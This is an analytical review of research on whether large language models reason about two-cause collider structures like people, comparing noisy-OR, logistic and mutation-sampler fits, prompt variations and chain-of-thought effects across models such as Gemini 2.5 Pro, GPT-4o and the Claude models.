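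GPT-4 is the exception. Its leak is near 0, but its two strengths are 0.13 and 0.90. This gap probably comes from the choice of questions, rather than from GPT-4 considering one cause weak and the other strong. In Dettki's list of the eleven predictions, the one about a single cause producing the effect always uses C2, and every question that requires reasoning back from the effect asks about C1. The second strength therefore depends mainly on predictions of the effect, and the first mainly on diagnosis. The fitted numbers imply that GPT-4 gave the effect a 90% chance when C2 alone was present, but that the absence of the effect lowered its estimate for C1 only from 49% to 46%. GPT-4 probably gave too little weight to the absence of the effect, whichever cause it was asked about.

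Four other settings needed two separate strengths, and in all four the first strength was again the lower one. C1 might be the weaker cause in these stories, although it came out as the stronger cause for all four models in the 2025 study, which used the same stories.

The raw answers show the same contrast with people as the index does. Dettki reports in the workshop paper that 24 settings explained away more strongly than people did. Only eight violated independence by more than 5 points.

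The models' rank correlations with people ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the top of that range even though its index is far from theirs. This is possible because rank correlation ignores the distances between answers. If a person answers 24, 72 and 90 to three questions and a model answers 0, 98 and 100, their rank correlation is 1. A model can therefore have high "alignment" with people on this measure even if their answers differ greatly in how rule-like they are.

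### How well the formula fits

The formula predicted held-out answers very well for some models and poorly for others. R² ranged from 0.277 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.998 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 0.937 for people, and eleven settings had a higher R² than that.

These scores appear to be for the average answer to each question, not for single answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, R² was 0.981 on the answers used in the fitting and 0.998 on held-out ones. A formula should not predict held-out answers better than the ones it was fitted to, but averages are easier to predict than single answers because much of the variation cancels out. The difference is large for GPT-5-nano at minimal effort, a less regular model, which had a held-out R² of 0.468 although the formula accounted for only 11% of the variation in its single answers.

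The same caution applies to the students. The thesis lists 240 human judgments, but 48 students answering eleven questions each would have given at least 528, so the entries are probably averages over several students. The 2025 study fitted the formula to each student separately, and the correlation between a student's answers and the fitted predictions averaged only 0.77. The high score of 0.937 therefore shows that the students' averaged answers are consistent with one another, but it is much weaker evidence of how consistent any one student was.

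The quality of the fit matters most for the seven settings that appear less rule-like than people:

| | Released | Leak | Strengths | Index | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 0.16 | 0.28 and 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | August 2025 | 0.20 | 0.28 and 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 2024 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
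| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | May 2025 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal effort | August 2025 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.47 |

Only Claude 3 Sonnet has both a lower index than people and a reasonably good fit. For the other six, the formula misses much of the pattern even in the averages, so a high leak doesn't show that the language model was allowing for unmentioned causes. Five of the six also explained away less than people. Most of the six did not answer as a causal model of this kind would, so it would be wrong to think of them as more human or more thoughtful about uncertainty.

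The models just above people are better candidates for graded answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 have indices of 0.53 and 0.56, and their held-out R² is as high as people's. Both came out in 2025 and were Anthropic's largest models at the time. In the thesis, Dettki associates the rule-following pattern with frontier models and the probabilistic one with smaller or older models, but the two Opus models are closer to people than to Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, their averages may hide some variation. The typical error for a single answer was 13 points for Opus 4.1, compared with 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

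The models in the tables were released between March 2023 and August 2025. *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, a version of the larger study for the Cognitive Science Society, has the same main conclusions, and its abstract names no newer models. The index does not rise steadily with time, so we can't simply extend a trend to the models of 2026. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 0.96, higher than GPT-5 at any effort level in the tables. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 0.90, while Claude Sonnet 4, released three months later, scores 0.75.

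### Other explanations for the gap

Most of the tested models had a higher index than the students, but the students answered with a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* raises the possibility that the slider encouraged answers near the middle, since a student who moves it less far than intended ends up closer to 50. Careless mistakes would have a similar effect on the averages, because someone who means to answer 100 can only miss by answering too low.

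To estimate how much this could matter, we can apply the largest correction that makes sense. The students' average answers covered 66 points of the scale, so this correction stretches them away from 50 until they cover all 100. Applying the same stretch to the answers that the fitted formula gives for people lowers the leak to about 0.1 and raises the strength to about 0.8, for an index of roughly 0.7. A narrow majority of the settings (16 of 29) would still be more rule-like than people, but the Claude Opus models would not.

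The slider explains less of the other differences. The same stretching would raise the students' explaining away only from 10 points to 15. A pull towards 50 makes an independence violation look smaller, so the slider can't have created one.

Averaging can also make a group's answers look graded when no individual's answer is. Suppose half the students treated a cause as certain to produce the effect and answered 100, while the other half had no idea and answered 50. The average would be 75, though nobody gave that answer. Fitting a model to such averages can therefore produce the same numbers for a group of people who reason in definite but different ways as for a single cautious reasoner.

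The separate fits in the 2025 study largely resolve this objection. When converted into probabilities, the students' average fitted values give the effect a 23% chance with neither cause present, 71% with one and 95% with both. The noisy-OR fit to the pooled answers gives 24%, 72% and 90%, so fitting people separately gives nearly the same results as fitting them together. The students are also unlikely to be split into two opposite groups, which an average of separate fits could conceal, because the fitted strengths varied less between students than they did for the language models between versions of the stories.

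The separate fits also show that GPT-4o has a lower leak than people, meaning it gives the effect a lower chance when neither cause is present. GPT-4o's average values put that chance at 1%, compared with 68% when one cause is present. Its larger "strength" in the logistic formula mostly reflects this low leak, because the students and GPT-4o judged one cause alone to be about equally effective. The later noisy-OR fit also gives GPT-4o a low leak, but in that fit GPT-4o treats a single cause as nearly sufficient, so the similarity on single causes depends on the study and the formula.

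The meaning of the leak is unclear because the prompts don't specify whether unmentioned causes count. A student who reads that urbanization and low interest in religion cause social mobility may well think of schools, taxes and inheritance. A language model was trained on far more text about all three than a student has read, but it may answer as if the prompt contained all the relevant information.

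The students' high leak is more surprising because the diagram in front of them showed only two causes, which should have encouraged them to assume there were no others. But the training phase may also have given them more time to imagine other causes. The existing data don't show whether it did.

An experiment could test whether the gap comes from different default assumptions or from rule-like reasoning. Researchers would tell some of the students and some of the language models that the two causes are the only ones, and tell the others that unknown causes are also at work. If the models' leak then rose about as much as the students' did, the original gap would be a difference in default assumptions. If the models' leak stayed near 0 even after they were told of other causes, the case for rule-like reasoning would be much stronger. Dettki suggests an easier first step, checking whether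 the models mention such causes when they write out their reasoning.

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest conclusion is that most of these models, given a short causal story and no further guidance, answer as if the story were complete, while the average student does not. Dettki and colleagues go a little further, writing that people "seem to account for unmentioned latent factors". The high leak is consistent with that, but it could also come from some hesitation with the slider.

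### When a low leak helps and when it harms

Dettki and colleagues see some value in the difference. Dettki's thesis opens with a tired judge on the 34th case of the day and a physician nine hours into a shift who prescribes an antibiotic "just in case". People in these situations give different answers to the same case, and Dettki argues that a system with stable, rule-like answers could compensate for this. It could also help where known human errors, such as weak explaining away, would do damage.

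Rule-like reasoning becomes a weakness when the list of causes is incomplete. Dettki and colleagues warn that it may break down when uncertainty is unavoidable.

Suppose the law grants a tax exemption on only two grounds, and a household has the exemption without meeting the first. It must then meet the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted values give the second ground a probability of more than 99%, while the students' values give 77%, which is too low. Now suppose a patient has a fever, the notes mention flu and a urinary infection as possible causes, and a test has ruled out flu. The formula gives the same two probabilities for a urinary infection, but here 99% would be far too high because many other illnesses cause fever.

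Gemini 2.5 Pro might not make the second mistake in practice. Its leak of 0.002 comes from stories about economies, societies and the weather, and a model with extensive medical knowledge might allow for other illnesses without being prompted to. The eleven questions have no correct answers, so they can't show whether a model raises its leak when a situation requires it.

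## What a good fit rules out and what it leaves open

Most of the leaks and strengths reported so far come from fitting the noisy-OR formula. Other formulas and procedures can give nearly the same answers while describing the reasoner differently, so we can conclude little from a fitted number until we know which alternatives would have fitted equally well.

### Two formulas for combining causes

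The logistic formula in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, which fitted those answers better than the noisy-OR, counts each cause as +1 when present and −1 when absent, multiplies it by its strength, adds a baseline, and turns the total into a probability:

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 × C1 + w2 × C2 + w0)))

If the two causes have equal strengths and only one is present, their effects cancel and only the baseline w0 remains. GPT-4o's average baseline of 0.77 gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.77)), or 0.68. This is close to the students' 0.71, even though GPT-4o's strength was more than twice theirs.

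In the thesis, Dettki switched to the noisy-OR because it is based on Cheng's theory and its fitted numbers are easier to interpret. The next table shows what each formula predicts from its fitted numbers, on the 0 to 100 scale.

| | People, logistic | People, noisy-OR | GPT-4o, logistic | GPT-4o, noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, given neither cause | 23 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect, given C2 only | 71 | 72 | 68 | 100 |
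| Effect, given both causes | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| C1, given no effect and no C2 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 4 |
| C1, given no effect but C2 present | 15 | 29 | 1 | 4 |

For GPT-4o, the two formulas' predictions for a single cause differ by 32 points. Part of the reason is that the noisy-OR, unlike the logistic formula, can't represent a judge who answers 1 for neither cause, 68 for one and 100 for both. It assumes that the causes fail independently, so if both together almost never fail, each must be strong alone. To match GPT-4o's logistic values for neither cause and for both, the noisy-OR needs a strength of about 0.94 for each cause.

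The answers themselves may also have changed. The thesis's prompt includes a sentence telling the model that each cause can bring about the effect on its own. The example prompt in the 2025 study lacks this sentence, so a reader might reasonably doubt that one cause is enough.

The 68% figure is also only an illustration, because the 2025 figures are averages over twelve separate fits. Two fits with baselines of 2.77 and −1.23 have an average baseline of 0.77. Their probabilities are 94% and 23%, which average 58%, not 68%. Researchers could avoid these problems by reporting the raw answers to the single-cause question, which need no formula.

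The last two rows show that the formulas differ when the effect is absent, and the students' answers can test this difference. Under the noisy-OR, knowing whether one cause is present doesn't change the probability of the other, while under the logistic formula, knowing that one is present makes the other less likely. The 2025 study reports that explaining away disappears when the effect is absent, which favours the noisy-OR, although the students' tendency to think that causes go together could also have hidden a small drop. So the formula with the better overall fit may still be wrong about a particular pattern.

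### The mutation sampler

Both formulas describe a judge who calculates exact probabilities. Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), propose that people instead imagine a few concrete cases and base their answers on them. They call their model the mutation sampler because each imagined case differs from the one before by at most one change.

The graded apple grower has a leak of 0.3, strengths of 0.6 and priors of 0.5. The grower first imagines either a tree with late pruning, a warm autumn and late growth or a tree with none of them, each equally often. Davis and Rehder call these two cases prototypes because people can see that they are consistent with the causal story without thinking about strengths.

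The grower then considers changing one feature, chosen at random. Suppose the first tree has all three features and the change would remove the warm autumn. The first tree has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.888 = 0.222 and the changed tree 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.180, so the changed tree is 0.81 times as probable. The model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the change if the number is below 0.81, which happens 81% of the time. If the model rejects the change, the grower counts the first tree again. The model always accepts a change to a more probable tree.

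After a few such steps, the grower answers from the imagined trees collected. To judge how likely late pruning is after a warm autumn, the grower finds the share of warm-autumn trees that also had late pruning.

These shares approach the exact probabilities as the number of samples grows. When there are few samples, the shares give too much weight to the two starting cases, in which the causes are either both present or both absent. The table shows this effect for the graded grower, calculated from the average number of visits to each case.

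| Samples, including the first | Late pruning, given a warm autumn | Late pruning, given no warm autumn | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 19 | −19 |
| 4 | 63 | 31 | −4 |
| 8 | 56 | 39 | 6 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 | 15 |

The grower's beliefs about apple trees are the same in every row, and only the number of samples changes. With eight samples, the grower shows the two errors typical of people, an independence violation and weak explaining away. With two samples, explaining away reverses, as it did for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

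### How much better the sampler fits

Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with exact calculation using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, gives the version for fits that minimise squared error:

AIC = n × log(SSE/n) + 2(p + 1)

Here n is the number of answers, SSE is the sum of the squared errors, and p is the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter adds 2 points. The sampler has one more parameter than the exact model because it also fits the average number of samples.

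The sampler had the better AIC in all 19 experimental conditions, which included 690 participants. The average AIC was 5,304.7 for the full sampler and 5,506.6 for exact calculation. Davis and Rehder also removed the sampler's assumptions one at a time. Its AIC rose only to 5,333.8 when it could jump to any case instead of changing one feature, but to 5,452.0 when it could start from any case, so the biased start accounts for most of its advantage over exact calculation.

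The 2025 study also fitted the sampler to the four language models. The table compares the sampler with the best exact model for each language model and gives the average error in points.

| | AIC, exact | AIC, sampler | Miss, exact | Miss, sampler | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 114.4 | 113.0 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 145.6 | 137.3 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 137.2 | 128.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
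| Claude 3 Opus | 112.1 | 111.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 120.4 | 121.0 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 5.2 |

The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 are large. Claude's gain of 0.4 is negligible, and the stricter penalty that statisticians recommend for small sets of answers would reverse it. For GPT-4o, the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for adding it.

GPT-3.5 averaged 2.2 samples, barely above the minimum of two. At that average, about four runs in five stop after a single step, so the answers depend mostly on the two prototypes and only slightly on the causal strengths. This suggests that GPT-3.5 treated the three variables as things that tend to occur together. It isn't evidence that GPT-3.5 imagined cases one by one, because a network that had only learned to associate the variables might answer the same way. The 2025 study concludes only that associative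 reasoning often sways language models as it does people.

### When the wrong model fits well

The sampler also shows how a good fit can mislead. Suppose the graded grower answers all eleven questions from eight samples each, and a researcher who doesn't know about the sampling fits the exact noisy-OR to the average answers. The best fit has a leak of 0.23, a strength of 0.63 and a prior of 0.48. The grower's real leak is 0.3 and their real strength is 0.6, so the index of rule-likeness comes out at about 0.4 instead of 0.3. The grower looks more rule-like than they are because sampling starts from cases where causes and effect agree, so it produces too few trees that grew late without a cause.

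R² for this fit is 0.95, and about 0.9 on held-out questions. Neither score would make the researcher suspect that the grower was sampling.

The fitted leak and strength are also almost identical to the students' values of 0.24 and 0.63. This match doesn't show that the students took eight samples, since the 2025 study used a different formula and estimated fewer for them. But if they sampled at all, their real leak may be higher than the fitted one. If so, the gap between people and the more exact language models is larger than it appears.

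### What the held-out score can detect

The held-out score concerns average answers. Dettki's formula for it contains one observed value for each held-out question. In 26 of the 29 settings with direct prompting, the error is smaller on held-out questions than on the answers used for fitting, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A high R² on averages still rules out a lot, including a judge who ignores causation and just keeps a tally. This judge starts at 50, adds 25 points for each of the other factors that is present and subtracts 25 for each that is absent. The answers about the effect are sensible: 0 with neither cause, 50 with one and 100 with both. But the tally makes one cause more likely whenever the other is present, which cannot happen under the noisy-OR. When the noisy-OR is fitted to this judge's answers, R² reaches only about 0.5, even on the answers used for fitting. A model with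 a held-out R² above 0.9 is therefore not tallying in this way.

Another judge follows four rules:

- The effect happens if either cause is present, and never otherwise.
- If the effect is absent, so are both causes.
- If the effect is present and one cause is absent, the other cause must be present.
- In all other cases, answer 50.

This judge does no arithmetic with probabilities, but agrees with the rule-like grower on ten of the eleven questions. They differ on how likely one cause is when the effect is present and the other cause is unknown, where the four rules give 50 and Bayes' rule gives 67. The noisy-OR predicts this judge's held-out answers with an R² of about 0.98. With direct prompting, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a clearly higher R².

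For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fit is good enough to rule out the four rules. Its held-out root-mean-square error is 1.6 points. If all of that error fell on one of the 11 questions, the miss would be 1.6 × √11, or about 5 points. The formula predicts about 66 for the question on which the two judges differ, so Gemini's average answer can't have been 50. For GPT-4o, the same calculation allows a miss of up to 24 points, so the four rules remain possible.

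Excluding the four rules doesn't establish that Gemini applies Bayes' rule, because a model could also answer about 66 by relying on a memorized result that two equally likely causes each have a two-thirds probability. But the comparison does show which question is worth examining. An overall score gives that question no more weight than any of the ten questions on which both judges agree.

### Numbers that the answers don't determine

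A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. In the noisy-OR, a single cause of strength m raises the probability of the effect by m × (1 − b), where b is the leak, so a higher leak makes the estimate of m less precise. If the students' average answer to the single-cause question were wrong by 5 points, the strength calculated from it would change by 0.07. For GPT-3.5, which has a leak of 0.61, the same error would change the strength by 0.13. The thesis gives one best value for each parameter and no margin of error, so this difference is easy to miss.

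Two of the Claude fits are extreme. When Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned in writing about prompts with invented names and irrelevant text, their fitted leaks were 0.997 and 0.996. Both strengths were about 0.12 and both priors were 0.500. With a leak of 0.997, the effect is almost certain whether or not its causes are present, so raising the strength from 0 to 1 moves the prediction only from 99.7 to 100. Learning that the effect occurred also barely changes the probability of its causes.

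Only the three questions where the effect is absent still depend on the strength, and they may have contributed little to the fits. Neither fit has a held-out score, which could happen if few questions had usable answers or if the answers hardly varied. The priors also suggest that the data had little influence, since their value of 0.500 is what the fitting program produces from an input of zero, and fitting may never have changed it. If so, the strength of 0.12 is arbitrary, because other values would fit equally well.

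The thesis nevertheless lists these two as the largest changes in leak between direct prompting and written reasoning, with rises of more than 0.8. If the fits are right, written reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's index from 0.70 to −0.88. A change that large in a capable model is more likely to come from a failed fit than from a new way of reasoning, so it would be safer to leave both out of any comparison.

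A similar problem is that a person who answers 50 to everything still gets an index of −0.5. GPT-5-nano at minimal effort comes fairly close to this, which a reader could suspect from its low R² on single answers but not from its index.

### Whether the model could have failed

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler criticised a common habit in psychology of supporting a theory by showing that it fits some data. They argued that a good fit is persuasive only if readers also know which results the theory could not have fit, and whether any of those results were plausible. They said readers also need to know how variable the data were, because measurements too imprecise to contradict a theory give it little support.

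The noisy-OR can't fit an independence violation or reversed explaining away, both plausible results, and it fit some language models badly. But it can fit any leak and any strength. A good fit is therefore evidence that the answers follow the collider structure, but much weaker evidence that a particular leak reflects an assumption behind the language model's answers.

Researchers can measure this weakness by simulation. Robert Wilson and Anne Collins recommend two checks in *Ten Simple Rules for the Computational Modeling of Behavioral Data* (2019). For parameter recovery, researchers simulate noisy answers from invented judges with known parameters, fit the model to those answers, and see whether the fit returns the original parameters. For model recovery, they simulate answers from each of several rival models, fit all the models to each set, and count how often the model that produced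 the answers fits best. The grower with eight samples is a single, noise-free example of what these checks can reveal.

Neither the 2025 study nor Dettki and colleagues report a recovery check, and Dettki's thesis doesn't describe one in its account of the fitting procedure. The omission matters little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its answers are so regular that almost any sensible method would find a low leak. It matters more for models near the human value, where a bias of 0.1 in the index could change whether a model falls above or below that value.

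Another way to test a model is to use it to predict a result before collecting the data. Rehder did this for the mutation sampler, using a network in which one variable causes two others, which both cause a fourth. If every cause makes its effect more likely, the all-present and all-absent cases are prototypes, and people should violate independence as usual. If one of the four links instead makes its effect less likely, no case is consistent with all the links, so the sampler has no prototype to start from and the violations should disappear.

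Rehder tested 112 undergraduates. The average violation was 9.6 points when all the links were positive, and 2.5 points in each of the two versions with a negative link. The exact model predicts no violation in any of these conditions, so it could not have predicted the difference.

The fits alone would have been far less convincing. In the versions with a negative link, AIC separated the samplers with and without prototypes by only 0.3 points. The version with prototypes fit about as well because its estimated number of samples rose to more than 30, about twice the estimate for the version without them. Rehder points out that the extra samples merely cancelled the effect of the unneeded prototypes. A fitted parameter can compensate for a mistake elsewhere in the model, and a leak or strength parameter could do the same.

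Other predictions of the sampler have had mixed results. It predicts that people will make more errors under a deadline because they have time for fewer samples. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that deadlines affected neither independence violations nor weak explaining away. The sampler also implies that someone who answers the same question twice may give different answers, because they may collect different cases each time. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* extends the model to cover this variation. Rehder reports that in a later comparison the sampler explained the variation better than slips of the hand or misread questions did.

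Two procedures with the same average answers can differ in how their answers vary, so the spread of answers can help distinguish them. The 2025 study collected language-model answers at five temperatures but reports only those at 0, the setting that removes most of the variation. The answers at higher temperatures would provide some of the missing evidence, although randomness in choosing words need not resemble randomness in imagining cases. A more direct test would be to give language models Rehder's network with one negative link. If their independence violations come from something like the sampler's prototypes, the violations should be smaller on that network, as the students' were.

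## Experiments that change the content, the clutter or the room to reason

A fit to one set of prompts can't show whether the fitted numbers describe how the language model reasons or only how it responds to those prompts. If a leak of 0.02 and a strength of 0.98 describe how a model reasons about two causes of one effect, both numbers should stay about the same when the prompt changes in ways irrelevant to the causes, such as an extra sentence about interest rates.

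Dettki varied the eleven questions in three ways and tested every combination, which gives eight conditions. The causes and the effect have either real names or random ten-character strings. The prompt is either clean or overloaded with irrelevant text. The model either gives only a number (direct prompting) or first reasons in writing (chain-of-thought).

With meaningless names and added text, a prompt reads roughly: "Researchers are studying u8jzPde0Ig, xLd6GncfBA and epfJBd0Kh8. High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8, lorem ipsum dolor sit amet. Weak xLd6GncfBA causes it too, and each can do so independently. You observe weak epfJBd0Kh8 and high u8jzPde0Ig. From 0 to 100, how likely is weak xLd6GncfBA?" This has the same structure as asking how likely a burglary is when the alarm is ringing and there has been an earthquake.

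The prompts with meaningless names remove the causal mechanism as well as the familiar words. In the original stories, a short explanation follows each causal claim, for instance that big cities offer many opportunities. The prompts with meaningless names have no such explanations and are half as long. Overload adds about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text to a story with real names, but 300 to one with meaningless names. Dettki reports that errors were largest when overload and meaningless names were combined, but the sevenfold difference in added text could explain that by itself.

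The table shows the index of rule-likeness (average strength minus leak) for four models, with held-out R² in brackets. For comparison, people score 0.39 (0.94) on the original stories. The thesis has no results for GPT-4 in the last two conditions.

| Names | Added text | Reply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | No | Number only | 0.98 (1.00) | 0.75 (0.90) | 0.51 (0.63) | −0.13 (0.28) |
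| Real | No | Reasoning first | 0.88 (0.98) | 0.51 (0.97) | 0.46 (0.91) | 0.57 (0.97) |
| Real | Yes | Number only | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.48 (0.98) | 0.34 (0.39) | 0.14 (0.31) |
| Real | Yes | Reasoning first | 0.88 (0.98) | 0.50 (0.96) | 0.30 (0.91) | 0.54 (0.95) |
| Meaningless | No | Number only | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.58 (0.84) | 0.74 (0.93) | 0.16 (0.59) |
| Meaningless | No | Reasoning first | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.58 (0.96) | 0.58 (0.92) | 0.68 (0.96) |
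| Meaningless | Yes | Number only | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.58 (0.75) | – | 0.33 (0.52) |
| Meaningless | Yes | Reasoning first | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.61 (0.96) | – | 0.72 (0.97) |

Adding irrelevant text around the real names barely changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's results under direct prompting. Its leak rises from 0.002 to 0.011, and its strength falls from 0.980 to 0.958. The results for the other three models change much more.

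### Meaningless names

For the typical model, meaningless names made little difference to the fit. Dettki tested 27 settings with both kinds of name under direct prompting, and the median held-out R² was 0.930 with real names and 0.927 with meaningless ones. Some models changed much more. GPT-4's R² rose from 0.632 to 0.929, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.694 to 0.365.

If a model's leak came from knowledge of other causes of social mobility or low humidity, meaningless names should lower it, because a name like epfJBd0Kh8 has no other known causes. The leak fell in 15 of the 27 settings, rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. Knowledge of particular other causes therefore doesn't explain the leak in most of these models. It might explain part of it in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whose leaks fell from 0.21 to 0.14 and from 0.19 to 0.11, although the formula also fitted both models less well.

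Unequal causal strengths are similarly hard to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* treats them as a sign that a model is using its knowledge of the subject. But five of the 30 settings with meaningless names still needed two separate strengths, about the same share as with real names. The prompts still contain adjectives such as "high" and "weak", which may make one cause sound stronger, or the difference may come from which questions ask about which cause.

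The same experiment would be more informative with people, but Dettki and colleagues have no human answers for meaningless names or for overloaded prompts. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) lists "causal elaboration" among the proposed explanations for independence violations. People consider or invent causes outside the description, which should be harder to do for a random string. If the students' leak of 0.24 fell sharply with meaningless names, the students who saw the real names were probably thinking of real causes that the description left out. If it stayed the same, hesitation with the slider would be a better explanation.

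The missing data also limit the comparison with people. *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* reports that most models lie above the human benchmark across the experimental conditions. In six of the eight conditions, however, it compares models' answers to altered questions with people's answers to the original ones.

### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant text to the real stories raised the leak and lowered the index in 17 of the 19 settings that allow a comparison under direct prompting. The two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano at minimal effort, already had poor fits without the added text. Some drops in the index were large, such as GPT-4.1's from 0.96 to 0.72 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.75 to 0.48, which is most of the way to the human value.

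Claude Sonnet 4's held-out R² rose at the same time, from 0.90 to 0.98. The formula fitted its answers well with and without the extra text, but the fit indicated much less rule-like reasoning when the 43 irrelevant tokens were present. A high held-out R² therefore shows that the answers to one version of the questions are consistent with each other, but not that the same leak and strengths will describe the answers to another version.

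A rise in the leak may not always mean that the model is allowing for unmentioned causes. Half of the overloaded stories contain a sentence from another story, such as one about interest rates in a story about humidity, and the other half contain Latin filler. Neither gives a reader any reason to expect more causes of low humidity, so the leak probably rises here because the model has become less certain or lost track of the story.

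Newer models are also sensitive to wording that leaves the evidence unchanged. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models the same statistics in an academic setting and in a request for practical advice. It measured how often they held back from a causal conclusion and named the specific problem with drawing one. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 100% of academic cases and 18.3% of practical ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91.7% and 6.7%. This task differs from the eleven questions, but the results suggest that a model that is cautious about causes in a laboratory story may be less cautious when someone asks it for advice.

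### Room to reason

Chain-of-thought helped the least regular models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's held-out R² on the original stories rose from 0.277 to 0.973, and its index from −0.13 to 0.57. In the workshop paper, Dettki reports that the lowest held-out R² among the models rose from 0.277 to 0.692.

Models that were already rule-like generally became less so. Dettki calls the decrease slight, which is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.98 to 0.88) but not of GPT-4o (0.96 to 0.67) or GPT-5 at medium effort (0.85 to 0.45). Across the 25 settings that Dettki tested both ways on the original stories, the index fell in 17 and the median dropped from 0.74 to 0.58. People score 0.39, so the typical gap between models and people narrows by nearly half when the models write out their reasoning first. The results still support the claim that most language models are more rule-like than people, but the size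 of the difference depends heavily on how researchers prompt the models.

The GPT-5 models become less open to other possibilities when they reason more before giving a reply that is only a number. GPT-5-nano's index was −0.25 at minimal effort, 0.51 at low, 0.74 at medium and 0.83 at high. The formula fits poorly at minimal effort, but held-out R² is above 0.95 at the other three levels, so the rise from 0.51 to 0.83 is not just the result of a bad fit becoming a good one.

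Perhaps models that are told to explain an answer add the caveats that people expect in an explanation, and then give a number that fits those caveats. The chain-of-thought prompt also requires a different output format, which could affect the number. The models' written explanations might help settle this, if they reflect how the models reached their answers.

### Does stability show causal computation?

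Dettki infers from this stability that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer these questions by "genuine causal computations" and not by matching surface patterns. The results do rule out one kind of pattern matching, which is recalling what people write about cities and social mobility. A model would have no such text to recall about u8jzPde0Ig, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same answers to both kinds of question.

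But a model using a learned template for this type of puzzle would give equally stable answers. The judge in the previous section who follows four rules, such as "if the effect is absent, so are both causes", would answer identically in all eight conditions, because those rules require knowing only which variables are causes and which variables are present. All the prompts share the same layout, two causal statements and eleven questions, so a model that recognised the layout could ignore everything else. Dettki also acknowledges that training may have made some models robust to nonsense variables.

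Stable answers don't guarantee good causal reasoning either. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes tests in which an effect was equally common with and without its supposed cause. The correct rating of the causal link was 0, but GPT-4o-mini's average was about 76. The models made this mistake with both familiar subjects and invented variable names, and the study found no evidence that the invented names lowered the ratings.

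A better test for a template is to change the causal structure and see whether the answers change as they should. Take the graded apple grower, who has a prior of 0.5 for late pruning, a strength of 0.6 and a leak of 0.3. Replace the warm autumn with dry soil, which prevents late growth in 60 of every 100 trees that would otherwise have had it. The formula then gives these probabilities of late pruning, on the 0 to 100 scale:

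| | Soil not dry | Dry soil |
|---|---|---|
| The tree grew late | 71 | 71 |
| The tree did not grow late | 29 | 45 |

If the tree grew late, learning that the soil was dry doesn't change how likely late pruning is, because dry soil reduces late growth by the same proportion in pruned and unpruned trees. If the tree didn't grow late, dry soil offers another explanation for the missing growth, so late pruning becomes more plausible again. This reverses the pattern for two ordinary causes, where learning about the second cause matters only when the effect is present. A model that applied a template for two ordinary causes would get both cases wrong, while a model that worked from the stated structure could get both right.

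Dettki proposes chains, in which one event causes a second and the second a third, and forks, in which one cause has two effects. Experiments could also leave the causal structure unstated. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) prints an item from Corr2Cause, a test in which the solver must infer the causal diagram from a list of correlations. The question was whether two of five variables have a common effect. The correct answer was yes, but a language model wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning and concluded that they have none. One failure is little evidence of how often this happens, but the item requires the solver to infer the structure, which the eleven questions do not, since their prompts state the collider.

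### Telling the model about other causes

None of the eight conditions changes what the prompt says about unstated causes. Nobody seems to have run the experiment suggested earlier, in which one version of the prompt rules out other causes and another says they are active.

The formula makes a precise prediction for the second version. Suppose that version states that social mobility is high in 30 of every 100 societies where neither cause is present. The table starts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted values on the original stories and changes only the leak.

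| | Leak as fitted | Leak of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, given neither cause | 0 | 30 |
| Effect, given one cause only | 98 | 99 |
| Cause, given the effect but not the other cause | 100 | 76 |
| Cause, given the effect and the other cause | 49 | 49 |
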